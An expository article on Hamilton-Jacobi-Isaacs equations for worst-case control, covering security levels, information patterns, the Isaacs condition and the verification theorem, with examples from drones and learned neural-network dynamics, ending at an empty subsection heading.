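# Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations for worst-case control: security levels and disturbance attenuation in learned dynamical systems

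## Controlling a system against the worst disturbance

Control theory studies how to steer things that change over time, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor. Almost all of them are also subject to disturbances that nobody controls, like wind or an unexpected load, and a designer has to decide how to allow for these. The most cautious approach assumes that an adversary picks the disturbances, and it uses the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation (HJI equation). This is a partial differential equation, which relates a function of several variables to its rates of change. Its solution gives the best result a controller can guarantee against the adversary from every starting condition. The equation is named partly after Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician who worked out the theory in the early 1950s while thinking about missiles that chase aircraft. Engineers now also want such guarantees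 for systems whose equations of motion nobody has written down, and which are described instead by a neural network or some other model fitted to data.

### State, control, disturbance and cost

Suppose a drone has to hover at a fixed spot in gusty wind. If we consider only its sideways motion, its state at any moment consists of its distance p from the spot and its velocity v. The state is the set of numbers that, together with the pushes that act from then on, determines the future motion. Position alone is not enough, because a drone drifting through the spot at two metres per second will move differently from one at rest there.

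The sideways thrust of the rotors is the control, u, and the push of the wind is the disturbance, d. For a drone of unit mass, Newton's law gives p' = v and v' = u + d, where the prime means the rate of change over time. Given the present state and the two pushes, these differential equations determine the direction and speed in which the state is moving. That gives the state a moment later, and repeating the calculation gives the whole path. The general form is x' = f(x, u, d), where x is the state and the function f is the system's dynamics.

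A feedback controller computes a drone's thrust from its measured state, so a drone two metres too far to the left gets a push to the right, whatever put it there. A controller could instead play back a list of thrusts written before take-off, but the first gust would make the list wrong.

To compare controllers, a designer assigns each flight a number, usually a cost with two parts. The running cost L(x, u, d) accumulates throughout the flight; for example, p² + u² penalizes being away from the target position and using thrust. The terminal cost g(x(T)) is added once, at the final time T, and depends on the drone's state at that time. The total is g(x(T)) + ∫ L(x, u, d) dt, with the integral taken from the start of the flight to T. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) uses the same form for problems with two players.

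The best behaviour depends heavily on the choice of cost. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT lecture notes, considers a brick that slides without friction under a force of at most 1 in either direction and has to come to rest at the origin. If the cost is the time taken, the best plan is to accelerate towards the goal at full force and then brake at full force. If the cost is the accumulated squared distance from the resting state, the brick approaches that state exponentially and never quite reaches it. Without a limit on the force or a penalty for using it, the best plan under either cost would be an infinite push, so a sensible problem needs one or the other.

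A reader can check much of the theory by hand on two systems whose state x is a single number. In x' = u + d, the control u and the disturbance d change the state directly. In x' = ax + u + kd, the state also affects its own rate of change. Without control or disturbance, an offset from zero grows if a is positive, like the tilt of a pole balanced on end, and shrinks if a is negative. The number k sets how strongly the disturbance enters. With the feedback rule u = −2x, the first system becomes x' = −2x + d. A constant disturbance d = 1 then drives the state toward 1/2, where x' = 0. Without feedback, the same disturbance would keep moving the state at constant speed indefinitely.

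Dynamic programming is the standard method for finding the feedback rule with the lowest cost. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, observed that comparing every possible sequence of decisions demands far more information than anyone needs in order to act. It is enough to know what to do now, given the present state. Suppose V(t, x), the lowest cost obtainable from state x between time t and the end, is already known. A decision made a short time h before t then only requires comparing the controls available at that instant, since each one costs about h times L and leads to a state whose remaining cost is known. The calculation therefore starts at the final time, where the remaining cost is the terminal cost, and works backwards. Bellman's principle of optimality justifies this procedure, because it says that whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal plan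 must be optimal from the state that decision produced. As h shrinks to zero, the backward recursion becomes a partial differential equation for V.

### Three attitudes to disturbance

That account left out the disturbance d, which is one reasonable approach. The designer plans for still air and relies on feedback to correct for the wind. This often works, but it gives no bound on how far the drone might drift from the spot.

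The designer can instead describe the wind by probabilities and minimise the expected cost. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, another part of the same notes, works through the case of linear dynamics, a cost quadratic in state and control, and independent Gaussian kicks at each step. The kicks raise the expected cost, but the best feedback rule is exactly the same as if the designer had ignored them. Real gusts last much longer than the interval between a controller's updates, so successive kicks are not independent, and the standard models therefore smooth the random signal with a filter. The designer then has to track the filter's state along with the drone's, and has to trust that the filter describes the wind accurately.

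The remaining approach is to guard against the worst disturbance. The designer specifies a set of possible disturbances, without probabilities, and looks for the controller whose cost is lowest when the most damaging one occurs. Tedrake defends this as modesty about modelling rather than pessimism. An engineer can state and test a guarantee that a drone will not crash while gusts stay below 35 miles per hour, but few people could write down a trustworthy distribution of gusts.

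The scalar system x' = −2x + d, with d between −1 and 1 and x starting at 0, shows how far apart the three answers can be. If we ignore d, we predict that x stays at 0. To average over d, we must also specify how likely its different patterns are. If a coin toss sets d to 1 or −1 every tenth of a time unit, the root-mean-square offset is about 0.15. If each push lasts a full time unit instead, it is about 0.38. The worst-case offset is 0.5 whatever the pattern, because at x = 0.5 the control pulls x back at a rate of 1, and no allowed push exceeds that.

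The guarantee of 0.5 is attractive because it assumes only that d stays between −1 and 1. However, it is more than three times the typical offset under the quick coin tosses. To guarantee 0.15, a designer would have to replace u = −2x with roughly u = −6.7x, which pushes more than three times as hard at any given offset, to guard against a sustained one-sided push that might never occur. Control engineers call this conservatism. The guarantee also depends entirely on the chosen interval. A steady d of 1.2 moves the state to 0.6, and nothing in the calculation indicates that this could happen.

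Designing for the worst disturbance sometimes makes a controller more robust. Morimoto and Atkeson (2002), in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, designed a controller for a simulated five-link walking robot against worst-case disturbances. The robot kept walking under unknown disturbances that caused both a hand-tuned controller and one designed with ordinary differential dynamic programming to fail. The minimax controller also used lower joint torques than the hand-tuned one, so worst-case design does not always require more force. The evidence comes from a single robot in simulation, and a hand-tuned controller is a weak baseline. The comparison with ordinary differential dynamic programming is more informative because the two methods differed mainly in how they treated disturbances.

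### From pursuit games to control engineering

The idea of an opponent came from military research. In 1948 Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that then worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. In recollections reprinted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography from the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, he described early discussions of how a missile should chase an aircraft. Someone would propose a scheme, such as a collision course, and someone else would find a manoeuvre that beat it. Isaacs concluded that one could not ask for the best pursuit without also asking for the best evasion, which made the subject a branch of game theory.

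Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, dates Isaacs's first paper on differential games, *Games of Pursuit*, to November 1951. In one of its problems, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot, and the pedestrian can only hope to hold out until rescue. Such problems became known as differential games because differential equations govern the motion while both players act at every instant. Isaacs's colleagues lost enthusiasm for the idea, and he remembered hearing "Too hard", "Not rigorous" and "No existence theorem". A journal rejected the first paper, which he thought was understandable because parts of it were crude and a bit erroneous.

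Isaacs set out the theory in four research memoranda around the end of 1954, as he was leaving RAND. *Differential Games I* introduces the concepts through pursuit, battle and aiming games, and *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) takes up the mathematical definition. Hardly anyone outside RAND read the memoranda, and the theory reached the public only in 1965, in the book *Differential Games*.

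Isaacs's theory centres on a rule he called the tenet of transition, which Bernhard identifies with Bellman's principle of optimality and credits Isaacs with finding independently. Bellman was writing RAND reports in the same years, and his 1954 paper also includes a two-player example, in which two gamblers play repeated rounds until one is ruined. The probability that the first ruins the second satisfies a backward recursion with a maximum over one player's choices and a minimum over the other's. Both men therefore went from one decision-maker to two, but Isaacs did so for continuous motion, where the mathematics is much harder.

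In the preface to *Differential Games*, excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs describes control theory as the theory of one-player differential games and points out that adding an opposing player turns a control problem into a game. Hans Witsenhausen, who reviewed the book in 1966, thought it timely for that reason.

Worst-case control treats the disturbance as the opposing player, even when it has no aims, like wind acting on a drone. In the 1960s, control engineers began to design minimax controllers, a name they took from statistics, which minimise a cost function under the worst disturbance or the worst error in the system's parameters. According to Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, these early attempts produced no general method because the theory of differential games was still too undeveloped, especially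 on what each player knows when acting. Two other approaches dominated the period, one allowing for small deviations from a nominal model and the other modelling disturbances as Gaussian.

H-infinity control limits how much a system can amplify the energy of a disturbance. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) traces its development from Peter Dorato and Rudolf Drenick's work in the 1960s. George Zames later recast the problem in terms of frequencies, and Keith Glover, John Doyle and Tamer Başar brought it back to equations in time and to games. In the game the paper describes, the control moves first and the disturbance responds, which gives the disturbance the advantage. This order is deliberate, because a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against a disturbance such as wind, which does not choose its moves to counter the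 control.

*Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) explains that the worst case would seem misguided as a description of noise, because most real noise spreads over many frequencies instead of concentrating on the one where the system is weakest. Engineers accept it because the same mathematics also covers errors in the model. If a model predicts a velocity of 1.0 and the true velocity is 1.1, the missing 0.1 can enter the equations as a disturbance. Such errors need not average out, and may well push the same way every time the system passes through the same state. For models fitted to data, this is probably a better reason to consider the worst case than external disturbances such as wind.

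### Dynamics not known in closed form

Isaacs's games start from dynamics given by a formula. A formula such as ax + u + kd is in closed form, meaning it is a short expression that a person can differentiate, minimise over u and maximise over d on paper. Dynamics can fail to be known in closed form in three senses, and each weakens a different part of a worst-case guarantee.

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows f. Tedrake's example is friction in a robot's joints; for the drone, the unknown part might be the airflow under the rotors near the ground. A designer may have a model that fits the measurements, but the true f differs from it by an unknown amount. Suppose a designer estimates from flight data that a = 1 in the system x' = ax + u + kd, and picks u = −1.1x. In the model, x' = −0.1x + kd, and offsets die away. If a is really 1.2, then x' = 0.1x + kd, and offsets grow even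 in still air. Modeling d carefully doesn't fix this if the set of possibilities leaves out the error in a.

In other cases, f is fully known but too big to analyse. A neural network trained to predict motion may have millions of numerical weights. Anyone who has them can compute the predicted velocity for any state, control and disturbance to as many digits as they like. If the network is itself the system under study, as in a learned simulator, there is no modelling error. But nobody can identify the worst disturbance at a given state by looking at the weights, or conclude from ten thousand test points that nothing odd happens between them. More flight data would not remove this obstacle, because it is computational.

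In the last case, the state itself is learned. A drone that navigates by camera may have no direct measurement of position or velocity. Instead, one network compresses each image, or a sequence of images, into a few hundred numbers, and a second network predicts how those numbers change. Researchers call this pair a world model. The dynamics still have the form x' = f(x, u, d), but the entries of x have no units or agreed meaning, and the first network may give nearly the same numbers for two situations that differ in an important way. Even if a sound proof shows that a controller keeps x within 0.5 of its target, whether the drone stays within half a metre of a mast or drifts into it depends on the network that reads the images.

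## Security levels: what a controller can guarantee

A game that fits in a small table can illustrate most of what a worst-case guarantee involves. Suppose a drone has to choose its posture before a gust arrives from the left or the right. Each number in the table is the penalty for a flight with that posture and gust direction.

| Posture | Gust from the left | Gust from the right | Largest cost |
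|---|---|---|---|
| Lean left | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Lean right | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Stay upright | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column gives the security level of each posture, which is the largest cost that an adversary controlling the gust could impose. The best security level is 4, from staying upright. If the drone could wait until it sensed the gust, it would lean into the wind and incur a cost of 1 or 2, depending on the gust's direction. An adversary who had to commit first would therefore send the gust from the right, for a cost of 2.

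Committing first never helps. Write J(u, d) for the cost of control u against disturbance d, and pick any control u₀ and any disturbance d₀. Then

min over u of J(u, d₀) ≤ J(u₀, d₀) ≤ max over d of J(u₀, d).

The left end does not depend on u₀ and the right end does not depend on d₀, so the inequality still holds when we choose d₀ to maximize the left end and u₀ to minimize the right end. This gives max min ≤ min max, which is 2 ≤ 4 in the table.

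Sometimes the two numbers agree because the game has a saddle point, a pair (u\*, d\*) from which neither player gains by moving alone: J(u\*, d) ≤ J(u\*, d\*) ≤ J(u, d\*). With the cost u² − d², for example, u = 0 and d = 0 form a saddle point, since each is the best choice whatever the other player does. The drone's table has no saddle point, because in each of its six cells one of the players could gain by switching.

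In a game played over time, the control player chooses a strategy α, which is a rule for setting the control throughout the flight, and d denotes the whole disturbance signal. The security level of α is the supremum of J(α, d) over all admissible disturbances, and the best security level is the infimum of these levels over all strategies. The article *Differential games* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics rates strategies in the same way. It separates the problem of finding the smallest level from that of deciding whether some strategy keeps the cost below a given number c. Engineers often need to solve only the second problem.

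Supremum and infimum replace maximum and minimum because a player may be able to approach an extreme value without reaching it. The rule u = −2x kept the system x' = u + d within 0.5 of zero when d stayed between −1 and 1, and u = −Kx keeps it within 1/K. If the cost is the largest distance from zero, the best security level among these rules is 0, but no finite K achieves it. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) warns that, in general, a game value may exist without any concrete strategy that attains it.

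### Who sees whose move

Suppose the controller chooses u to minimize the cost (u − d)² and the adversary chooses d to maximize it, with both u and d between −1 and 1. If the controller chooses first, the adversary picks the endpoint farther from u, and the cost is (1 + |u|)². The controller's best choice is then u = 0, at a cost of 1. If the adversary chooses first, the controller sets u = d and the cost is 0. The lowest cost the controller can guarantee is called the upper value when the adversary has the information advantage (here 1) and the lower value when the controller has it (here 0).

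A running cost of (u − d)² over a flight of length T does not depend on the state, so the example works for any dynamics. If the adversary sees the current u at every instant before choosing d, it can make the cost grow at a rate of (1 + |u|)². This rate is at least 1, and the controller can hold the total to T by keeping u at 0. If the controller sees the current d instead, it can keep the total at 0. Over ten time units, the guaranteed cost is therefore 10 or 0 depending only on which player sees the other's current move, since the system, the running cost and the limits on both players are the same. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) works through an example with this running cost, obtains the same integral of (1 + |u|)², and concludes that the upper and lower values differ.

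In this example, the adversary's unrealistic ability to see the controller's current choice does not inflate the upper value. Suppose we divide the flight into short intervals, neither player sees the other's current choice, and a fair coin sets d to 1 or −1 in each interval. The average cost of any u is then ½(u − 1)² + ½(u + 1)² = u² + 1, which is never less than 1, so the random disturbance does as much damage on average as an adversary who sees every move.

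Game theorists call such randomised play a mixed strategy. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) uses mixed strategies to make upper and lower values coincide in games where they would otherwise differ. With mixed strategies, both values in the drone's table are 3.5. The drone achieves this average against either gust by leaning left with probability 3/8 and right with probability 5/8. This is better than the 4 from staying upright, but it is an average over the drone's own random choices. A single flight can still reach 6, so a designer who has to keep every flight below 5 cannot use this strategy.

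Such gaps are less common in practice than the example might suggest. Roxin (1969), in *Axiomatic Approach in Differential Games*, called the cases where a player needs to know the opponent's present move pathological, because the state usually contains all the relevant information. In the system x' = ax + u + kd with running cost x² + u², u and d never appear in the same term, so at any instant the best choice of one does not depend on the current choice of the other. The Isaacs condition holds exactly when the order of moves does not matter in this way.

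### Open-loop, feedback and nonanticipative strategies

An open-loop strategy is a list of moves fixed in advance as a function of time. Let x' = u + d start from 0, where the controller chooses u and the adversary chooses d, both between −1 and 1, and let the cost be the final distance from zero, |x(T)|. If the controller commits first, its moves add up to some total displacement, and an adversary who knows them can push steadily in the same direction, so the cost is at least T. If the adversary commits first, a controller who knows d can play u = −d, and the cost is zero. Open-loop play thus heavily favours whoever chooses second, because that player knows all of the opponent's future moves.

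This gap appears even though u and d enter the dynamics separately and the Isaacs condition holds. *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation* (2012) reports a similar counterexample by Rainer Buckdahn, which works with or without random noise. So a game can lack a value because of the strategies allowed rather than because of the system.

A feedback strategy sets the control from the current time and state, u = φ(t, x). If both players use feedback, each sees the state but not the other's current move, so neither has an information advantage. The best feedback rules are often discontinuous, however, and the equation of motion may then have no solution. Consider the rule u = 1 when x ≤ 0 and u = −1 when x > 0, with no disturbance. Starting from x = 0, the state cannot stay there, because u = 1 pushes it up. It cannot rise either, because u = −1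 would push it back as soon as it became positive. The equation therefore has no solution. Other discontinuous rules allow several solutions, which makes the cost of the flight ambiguous.

Frankowska and Quincampoix (1992), in *Isaacs' Equations for Value-Functions of Differential Games*, treat both feedback and a more abstract kind of strategy. To define the value with feedback, they have to assume that a saddle point exists and that its strategies produce unique trajectories, which is a good part of what one would like to prove.

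The more abstract kind is the nonanticipative strategy, which Bernhard credits to Roxin and Pravin Varaiya. It is a rule that assigns a reply path to each whole path the opponent might take. If two of the opponent's paths agree up to time t, the replies must also agree up to t. The rule d(t) = −u(t) qualifies, but d(t) = −u(t + 1) does not, because it uses a future move. Such a strategy favours the player who holds it, because that player can respond to the opponent's present move as well as past ones. Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton developed the idea in 1972, and many papers now call these Elliott-Kalton strategies.

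Varaiya first used the idea for pursuit games, where the pursuer's strategy responds to the evader's path. Roxin recounts that Varaiya proved a best pursuit strategy exists whenever the pursuer can catch the evader, but could not in general provide a corresponding best evasion strategy. This is encouraging for worst-case control because a designer plays only one side, and the pursuer's guaranteed capture time holds even though the game lacks a saddle point.

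With these strategies, the upper value is the supremum over the adversary's rules β of the infimum over control paths u of J(u, β[u]). The order is reversed from the min max in the table because β is a complete set of replies, while a move in the table was a single choice. In the one-shot game (u − d)², the adversary's best β assigns d = −1 to every u ≥ 0 and d = 1 to every u < 0, so the controller minimises (1 + |u|)², as before.

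However, the short proof that max min ≤ min max no longer applies. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, point out that the two values now come from optimising over different pairings of rules and paths, so neither is obviously larger. They still prove that the lower value is at most the upper value, by comparing the differential equations that the two values satisfy.

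### Why the upper value is the prudent number

A drone's controller detects a gust only after the gust has begun to move the drone, so the information pattern behind the upper value is much closer to the drone's situation. In the running-cost example, no feedback rule can guarantee a cost below T, because someone who knows the rule can work out a disturbance that opposes it throughout the flight.

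Relying on the lower value can produce a controller that does worse than doing nothing. A designer who believes in the guaranteed cost of 0 might build a controller that copies the gust from a moment ago, u(t) = d(t − ε), because it can't copy the present one. If d flips between 1 and −1 every ε, the copy is wrong every time and the cost accumulates at a rate of 4, for a total close to 4T. A controller that did nothing would have a total cost of T.

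The upper value is also the value of a well-defined game, even when it differs from the lower value. *Asymptotic Perron's method and simple Markov Strategies in stochastic games and control* (2014) analyses a game in which both players see the state and one also sees the other's actions in real time. With this advantage written into the rules, the game has a single value. Recent work on safety also gives one player this advantage. In *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), the environment knows the control up to and including the present, while the controller has only state feedback. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) does the same and describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative.

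A security level is a worst-case cost rather than an expected cost. If the gusts in the table come from either side with equal probability, leaning left and leaning right both cost 3.5 on average, and staying upright costs 4. Staying upright never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the probability of a left gust, so a designer would choose it only for its worst-case guarantee.

A security level also does not require the players to be in equilibrium. *Noncooperative Games*, a textbook lecture, gives the example of an engineer who wants a current of 1 amp from a 1-volt source, using resistors whose true resistance may differ from the nominal value by up to 10 per cent. Ordering 100/99 ohms keeps the current between 0.9 and 1.1 amps, so the error is at most 0.1, and no other order guarantees a smaller error. With an order of 1 ohm, the current could reach 1.111 amps, an error of 0.111. The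 100/99-ohm order is not part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would want to change after seeing the other's choice. An engineer who knew that the resistor would come out 10 per cent high would order a smaller one and get no error. The guarantee of 0.1 holds even though the game has no equilibrium in definite choices.

Most resistors will do better than 0.1, and the guarantee doesn't specify how many or by how much, so the 0.1 is not a forecast either.

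### Nature is not malicious

People new to worst-case design often object that wind has no intentions, so they see no reason to design against an opponent that does. The lecture on resistors partly encourages this objection by describing the engineer's opponent as an "unforgiving nature", although it also calls that opponent a fictitious entity.

The guarantee does not depend on the opponent's motives. If the supremum of the cost over a set of disturbances is 4, every disturbance in the set gives a cost of at most 4, regardless of what produced the disturbance.

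Once the controller's feedback strategy is fixed, disturbances that react to the state can do no more damage than disturbances written down in advance as functions of time, according to a lemma that Bernhard attributes to Leonard Berkovitz. If a reacting opponent's pushes during a flight were recorded and replayed blindly, they would produce the same flight. This answers the objection that wind, unlike the adversary, cannot react. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) similarly justifies the adversary's advantage by noting that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control.

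Part of the objection still holds, because minimising the worst case can raise the average cost. Suppose nine gusts in ten come from the right. Leaning right then has an average cost of 2.3, while staying upright has a cost of 4 on every flight. Choosing the smallest security level lowers the worst case from 5 to 4 but raises the average cost by 1.7 per flight. If the drone can survive a cost of 5, it would be better to rule out leaning left, whose worst case is 6, and choose between the other two postures on average cost. A designer can use worst-case analysis in this way to set a limit, without minimising the worst case, and make the rest of the decision with ordinary statistics.

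The size of the admissible set matters at least as much. For example, a limit on the disturbance's total energy would rule out the endless push in one direction that a bound at each instant allows. Gim and colleagues weaken the adversary differently, by letting it choose only the probability law of the disturbance at each instant, from laws within a fixed distance of the one estimated from data. At distance zero, the adversary has no choice and the designer relies entirely on the estimate. A larger distance gives more protection but makes the controller more conservative. The designer can choose the distance so that the true law falls inside the set with, say, 95 per cent confidence, but the guarantee then applies to motion averaged over that law, and an individual gust can still do worse.

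## The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

We can find the best security level in a table of three postures and two gusts by reading along its rows, but a flight of even two seconds allows infinitely many control and disturbance signals, which no table could list. For one decision-maker, Bellman's backward recursion avoids listing them by comparing only the moves available at a single instant. The recursion also works for two players, as long as each step accounts for which player sees the other's move, and it becomes the HJI equation as the time steps shrink to zero.

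### From a short step to a differential equation

Let V(t, x) be the upper value of the game that starts at time t in state x. This is the lowest cost the controller can guarantee between t and the final time T if the adversary sees each control before choosing the disturbance. Suppose we already know V at the slightly later time t + h. During the step in between, the running cost adds up to about h L(x, u, d), and the state moves to about x + h f(x, u, d). From there on, the best guarantee is the known value at the new time and state. Therefore

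V(t, x) ≈ min over u, max over d of [h L(x, u, d) + V(t + h, x + h f(x, u, d))].

The maximum stands inside the minimum because the adversary picks d with u already in view.

This formula treats u and d as constant during the step. A controller that varied u within the step would gain nothing, because the adversary could respond to each new u immediately. The state moves only a distance proportional to h, so if L and f vary smoothly with the state, the resulting error in the cost is proportional to h² and disappears in the limit.

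If V is smooth, we can expand it to first order:

V(t + h, x + h f) ≈ V(t, x) + h V_t + h V_x · f.

V_t is the rate at which V changes with time when the state is held fixed. V_x is the gradient of V, which lists the rate at which V changes as each component of the state increases. The dot product V_x · f multiplies each entry by the rate at which that component changes and adds the results, which gives the rate of change of V due to the state's motion.

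Neither V(t, x) nor h V_t depends on u or d, so both come outside the minimum and maximum, and V(t, x) cancels against the left side. Dividing the rest by h and letting h go to zero gives the HJI equation:

The value function V(t, x) is the lowest cost the controller can guarantee from state x at time t, whatever the disturbance does. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation V_t + min over u, max over d of [L(x, u, d) + V_x · f(x, u, d)] = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x). Here u is the control, d is the disturbance, f defines the system dynamics ẋ = f(x, u, d), L is the running cost, and g is the cost at the final time T.

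As in Bellman's recursion, the calculation runs backwards from the final time.

Bernhard calls the expression in brackets the Hamiltonian. With a separate vector λ in place of the gradient, it is H(x, λ, u, d) = L(x, u, d) + λ · f(x, u, d). The gradient measures how fast the guaranteed cost changes with the state. If V_x = 3 in a scalar system, a drift of +0.1 raises the guaranteed cost by about 0.3, so the minimizing player can accept up to about 0.3 in extra running cost to prevent that drift. When both players choose their best moves, the guaranteed remaining cost falls at exactly the rate at which the running cost accumulates.

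Many proofs treat only a terminal cost, which loses no generality. Frankowska and Quincampoix add a state y with y' = L to accumulate the running cost, then use g(x(T)) + y(T) as the terminal cost.

Without a disturbance, the same derivation gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of ordinary optimal control:

V_t + min over u of [L(x, u) + V_x · f(x, u)] = 0.

The extra maximum changes the shape of the equation. For a fixed u, the bracket is an affine function of the gradient, and a minimum of affine functions is concave, while a maximum over d is convex. Suppose the wind carries a drone along instead of pushing on it, so that p' = v + d and v' = u, with |u| ≤ α and |d| ≤ β. With no running cost, the minimum and maximum come to v V_p − α|V_v| + β|V_p|, which is concave in V_v and convex in V_p. Methods that rely on concavity therefore do not carry over from one player to two. Yang, Gim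 and Kim (2026) warn in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* that a neural network trained directly to satisfy such an equation can settle on a poor solution. Their version of the game also includes random noise, which adds a term in the second derivatives of V and smooths the solution.

Without noise, the weak point of the derivation is its assumption that V has a gradient. *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions* (Lions and Souganidis, 1984) describes the link between value and equation as formal because value functions usually have kinks, where they have no gradient. The equation then needs a generalised kind of solution.

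### The Isaacs condition

If the controller sees the disturbance before choosing, the same steps put the maximum on the outside and give the lower equation:

V_t + max over d, min over u of [L(x, u, d) + V_x · f(x, u, d)] = 0.

Let H⁺(x, λ) be the min-max of the Hamiltonian and H⁻(x, λ) its max-min. H⁻ is never larger than H⁺, for the same reason as in the drone's table. The Isaacs condition is that H⁺ = H⁻ at every state x and every vector λ. It has to cover every λ because we don't know the gradient of V before solving the equation. When the condition holds, the upper and lower equations are the same, and Frankowska and Quincampoix show that the upper and lower values are then equal under mild assumptions on f and g.

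The condition holds whenever u and d enter additively. Suppose f(x, u, d) = f₁(x, u) + f₂(x, d) and L(x, u, d) = L₁(x, u) + L₂(x, d). The Hamiltonian then splits into

[L₁(x, u) + λ · f₁(x, u)] + [L₂(x, d) + λ · f₂(x, d)].

The controller minimises the left bracket and the adversary maximises the right one. Neither choice affects the other, so the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't matter. The cost has to split as well as the dynamics, which is why the running cost (u − d)² caused trouble earlier even for systems whose dynamics split. Bernhard notes that pursuit games automatically meet both requirements when the payoff is the time until capture, because each player steers only its own vehicle.

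The condition can also hold without additive inputs. Yang and colleagues assume that the Hamiltonian curves upwards in u and downwards in d over convex, bounded sets, which guarantees a unique saddle point at each state and gradient.

A neural network that takes x, u and d as inputs need not fit either description, because its hidden units apply a nonlinear function to weighted sums of all three. Two hidden units are enough to break the condition. Suppose one receives u − d, the other receives d − u, and each outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Their outputs add up to |u − d|, so the learned dynamics are x' = |u − d|. Both players choose numbers between −1 and 1. With no running cost, the Hamiltonian is λ|u − d|.

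If λ is positive, the adversary benefits when the state moves fast and the controller benefits when it stays still, so both make the same choices as with the cost (u − d)², and H⁺ = λ while H⁻ = 0. If λ is negative, the controller benefits from speed instead, so H⁺ = 0 and H⁻ = λ. The condition therefore fails at every λ except zero. Substituting into the two equations confirms that, with terminal cost x(T), the upper value is x + (T − t) and the lower value is x, so the two guarantees for the same network differ by 2 over a horizon of two time units.

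Randomised play closes the gap between H⁺ and H⁻ on average, as it did for the drone's table. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* averages the dynamics over each player's random choice. The average Hamiltonian is linear in each player's probabilities, so, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of the min and max doesn't matter. For the two-unit network, λ replaces both H⁺ and H⁻.

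Checking the condition for a large network would mean solving a min-max problem at every state and gradient, which is rarely feasible. A designer can avoid this check by using the upper equation throughout, or by restricting the model to the form f₀(x) + G(x)u + K(x)d, where networks produce f₀, G and K. This form makes the inputs additive by construction. However, it cannot represent a gust that makes the rotors less effective, because the effect of u then depends on d.

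This restricted form, called affine, also makes the minimum and maximum easy to find. With no running cost and a separate limit on each input, the best choice for each input is always one of its two extreme values. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses this property for simulators whose equations are unavailable. Since n + 1 evaluations determine an affine function of n controls, the method needs 11 simulator calls at each state for ten controls, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations of extremes. If the simulator is not affine, trying only extreme controls may miss a better one, so any resulting error in the computed guarantee is on the cautious side. Trying only extreme disturbances could miss the most harmful one and overstate the system's safety. For systems without a simulator, *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and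 Choi, 2026) replaces the Hamiltonian with a cautious bound computed from recorded trajectories.

### The verification theorem

The derivation started from the value and arrived at the equation, but in practice a designer has a function that solves the equation and wants to know whether it is the value. The verification theorem confirms that it is if the function is smooth, and the proof also produces the strategies.

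Suppose V is smooth, satisfies the upper equation and equals g at time T. Let u\*(t, x) be the control that attains the outer minimum, and let the controller use it against any disturbance signal at all. By the chain rule, V changes along the resulting path at the rate V_t + V_x · f(x, u\*, d). Adding the running cost gives

V_t + L(x, u\*, d) + V_x · f(x, u\*, d) ≤ V_t + max over d of [L(x, u\*, d) + V_x · f(x, u\*, d)] = 0.

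So V falls at least as fast as the running cost accumulates. Integrating from t to T gives g(x(T)) − V(t, x) ≤ −∫ L ds, and therefore

g(x(T)) + ∫ L ds ≤ V(t, x).

The left side is the total cost of the flight, so u\* guarantees V.

The adversary can enforce the same number. For each u that the controller might use, let d\*(t, x, u) attain the inner maximum. Then, whatever the controller does,

V_t + L(x, u, d\*) + V_x · f(x, u, d\*) ≥ V_t + min over u, max over d of [L + V_x · f] = 0,

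and integration gives a total cost of at least V(t, x). No controller can therefore guarantee less against an adversary with the information advantage. In general this adversary has to see u. Under the Isaacs condition, it can use a rule d\*(t, x) that depends only on time and state, and the two feedback rules form a saddle point.

The first half of the proof uses only an inequality. If V_t plus the maximum over d is at most zero under some control rule, and V is at least g at time T, then V is an upper bound on the cost of that rule, even if V does not solve the HJI equation. The proof also requires the feedback rules to produce well-defined paths, which discontinuous rules may not do. *Verification theorem related to a zero sum stochastic differential game* (2024) relaxes the smoothness requirement for games with random noise by using a chain rule for less regular functions.

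A case where V really is smooth is x' = u + d/2 with running cost ½u² − ½d² and terminal cost ½x². Neither input has a limit, but the adversary pays for its pushes. The minimising control is u = −V_x, the maximising disturbance is d = V_x/2, and the HJI equation becomes V_t − (3/8)V_x² = 0. The solution is

V(t, x) = x² / (2 + 1.5(T − t)).

With four time units left and x = 1, the value is 1/8. If both players follow their rules, u stays at −1/4 and d at 1/8 while x falls steadily from 1 to 1/4. The control contributes 1/8 to the cost, the disturbance subtracts 1/32, and the terminal cost adds 1/32, for a total of 1/8. If the adversary does nothing and the controller keeps the same rule, the cost is about 0.10.

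### How far can bounded pushes move the final state?

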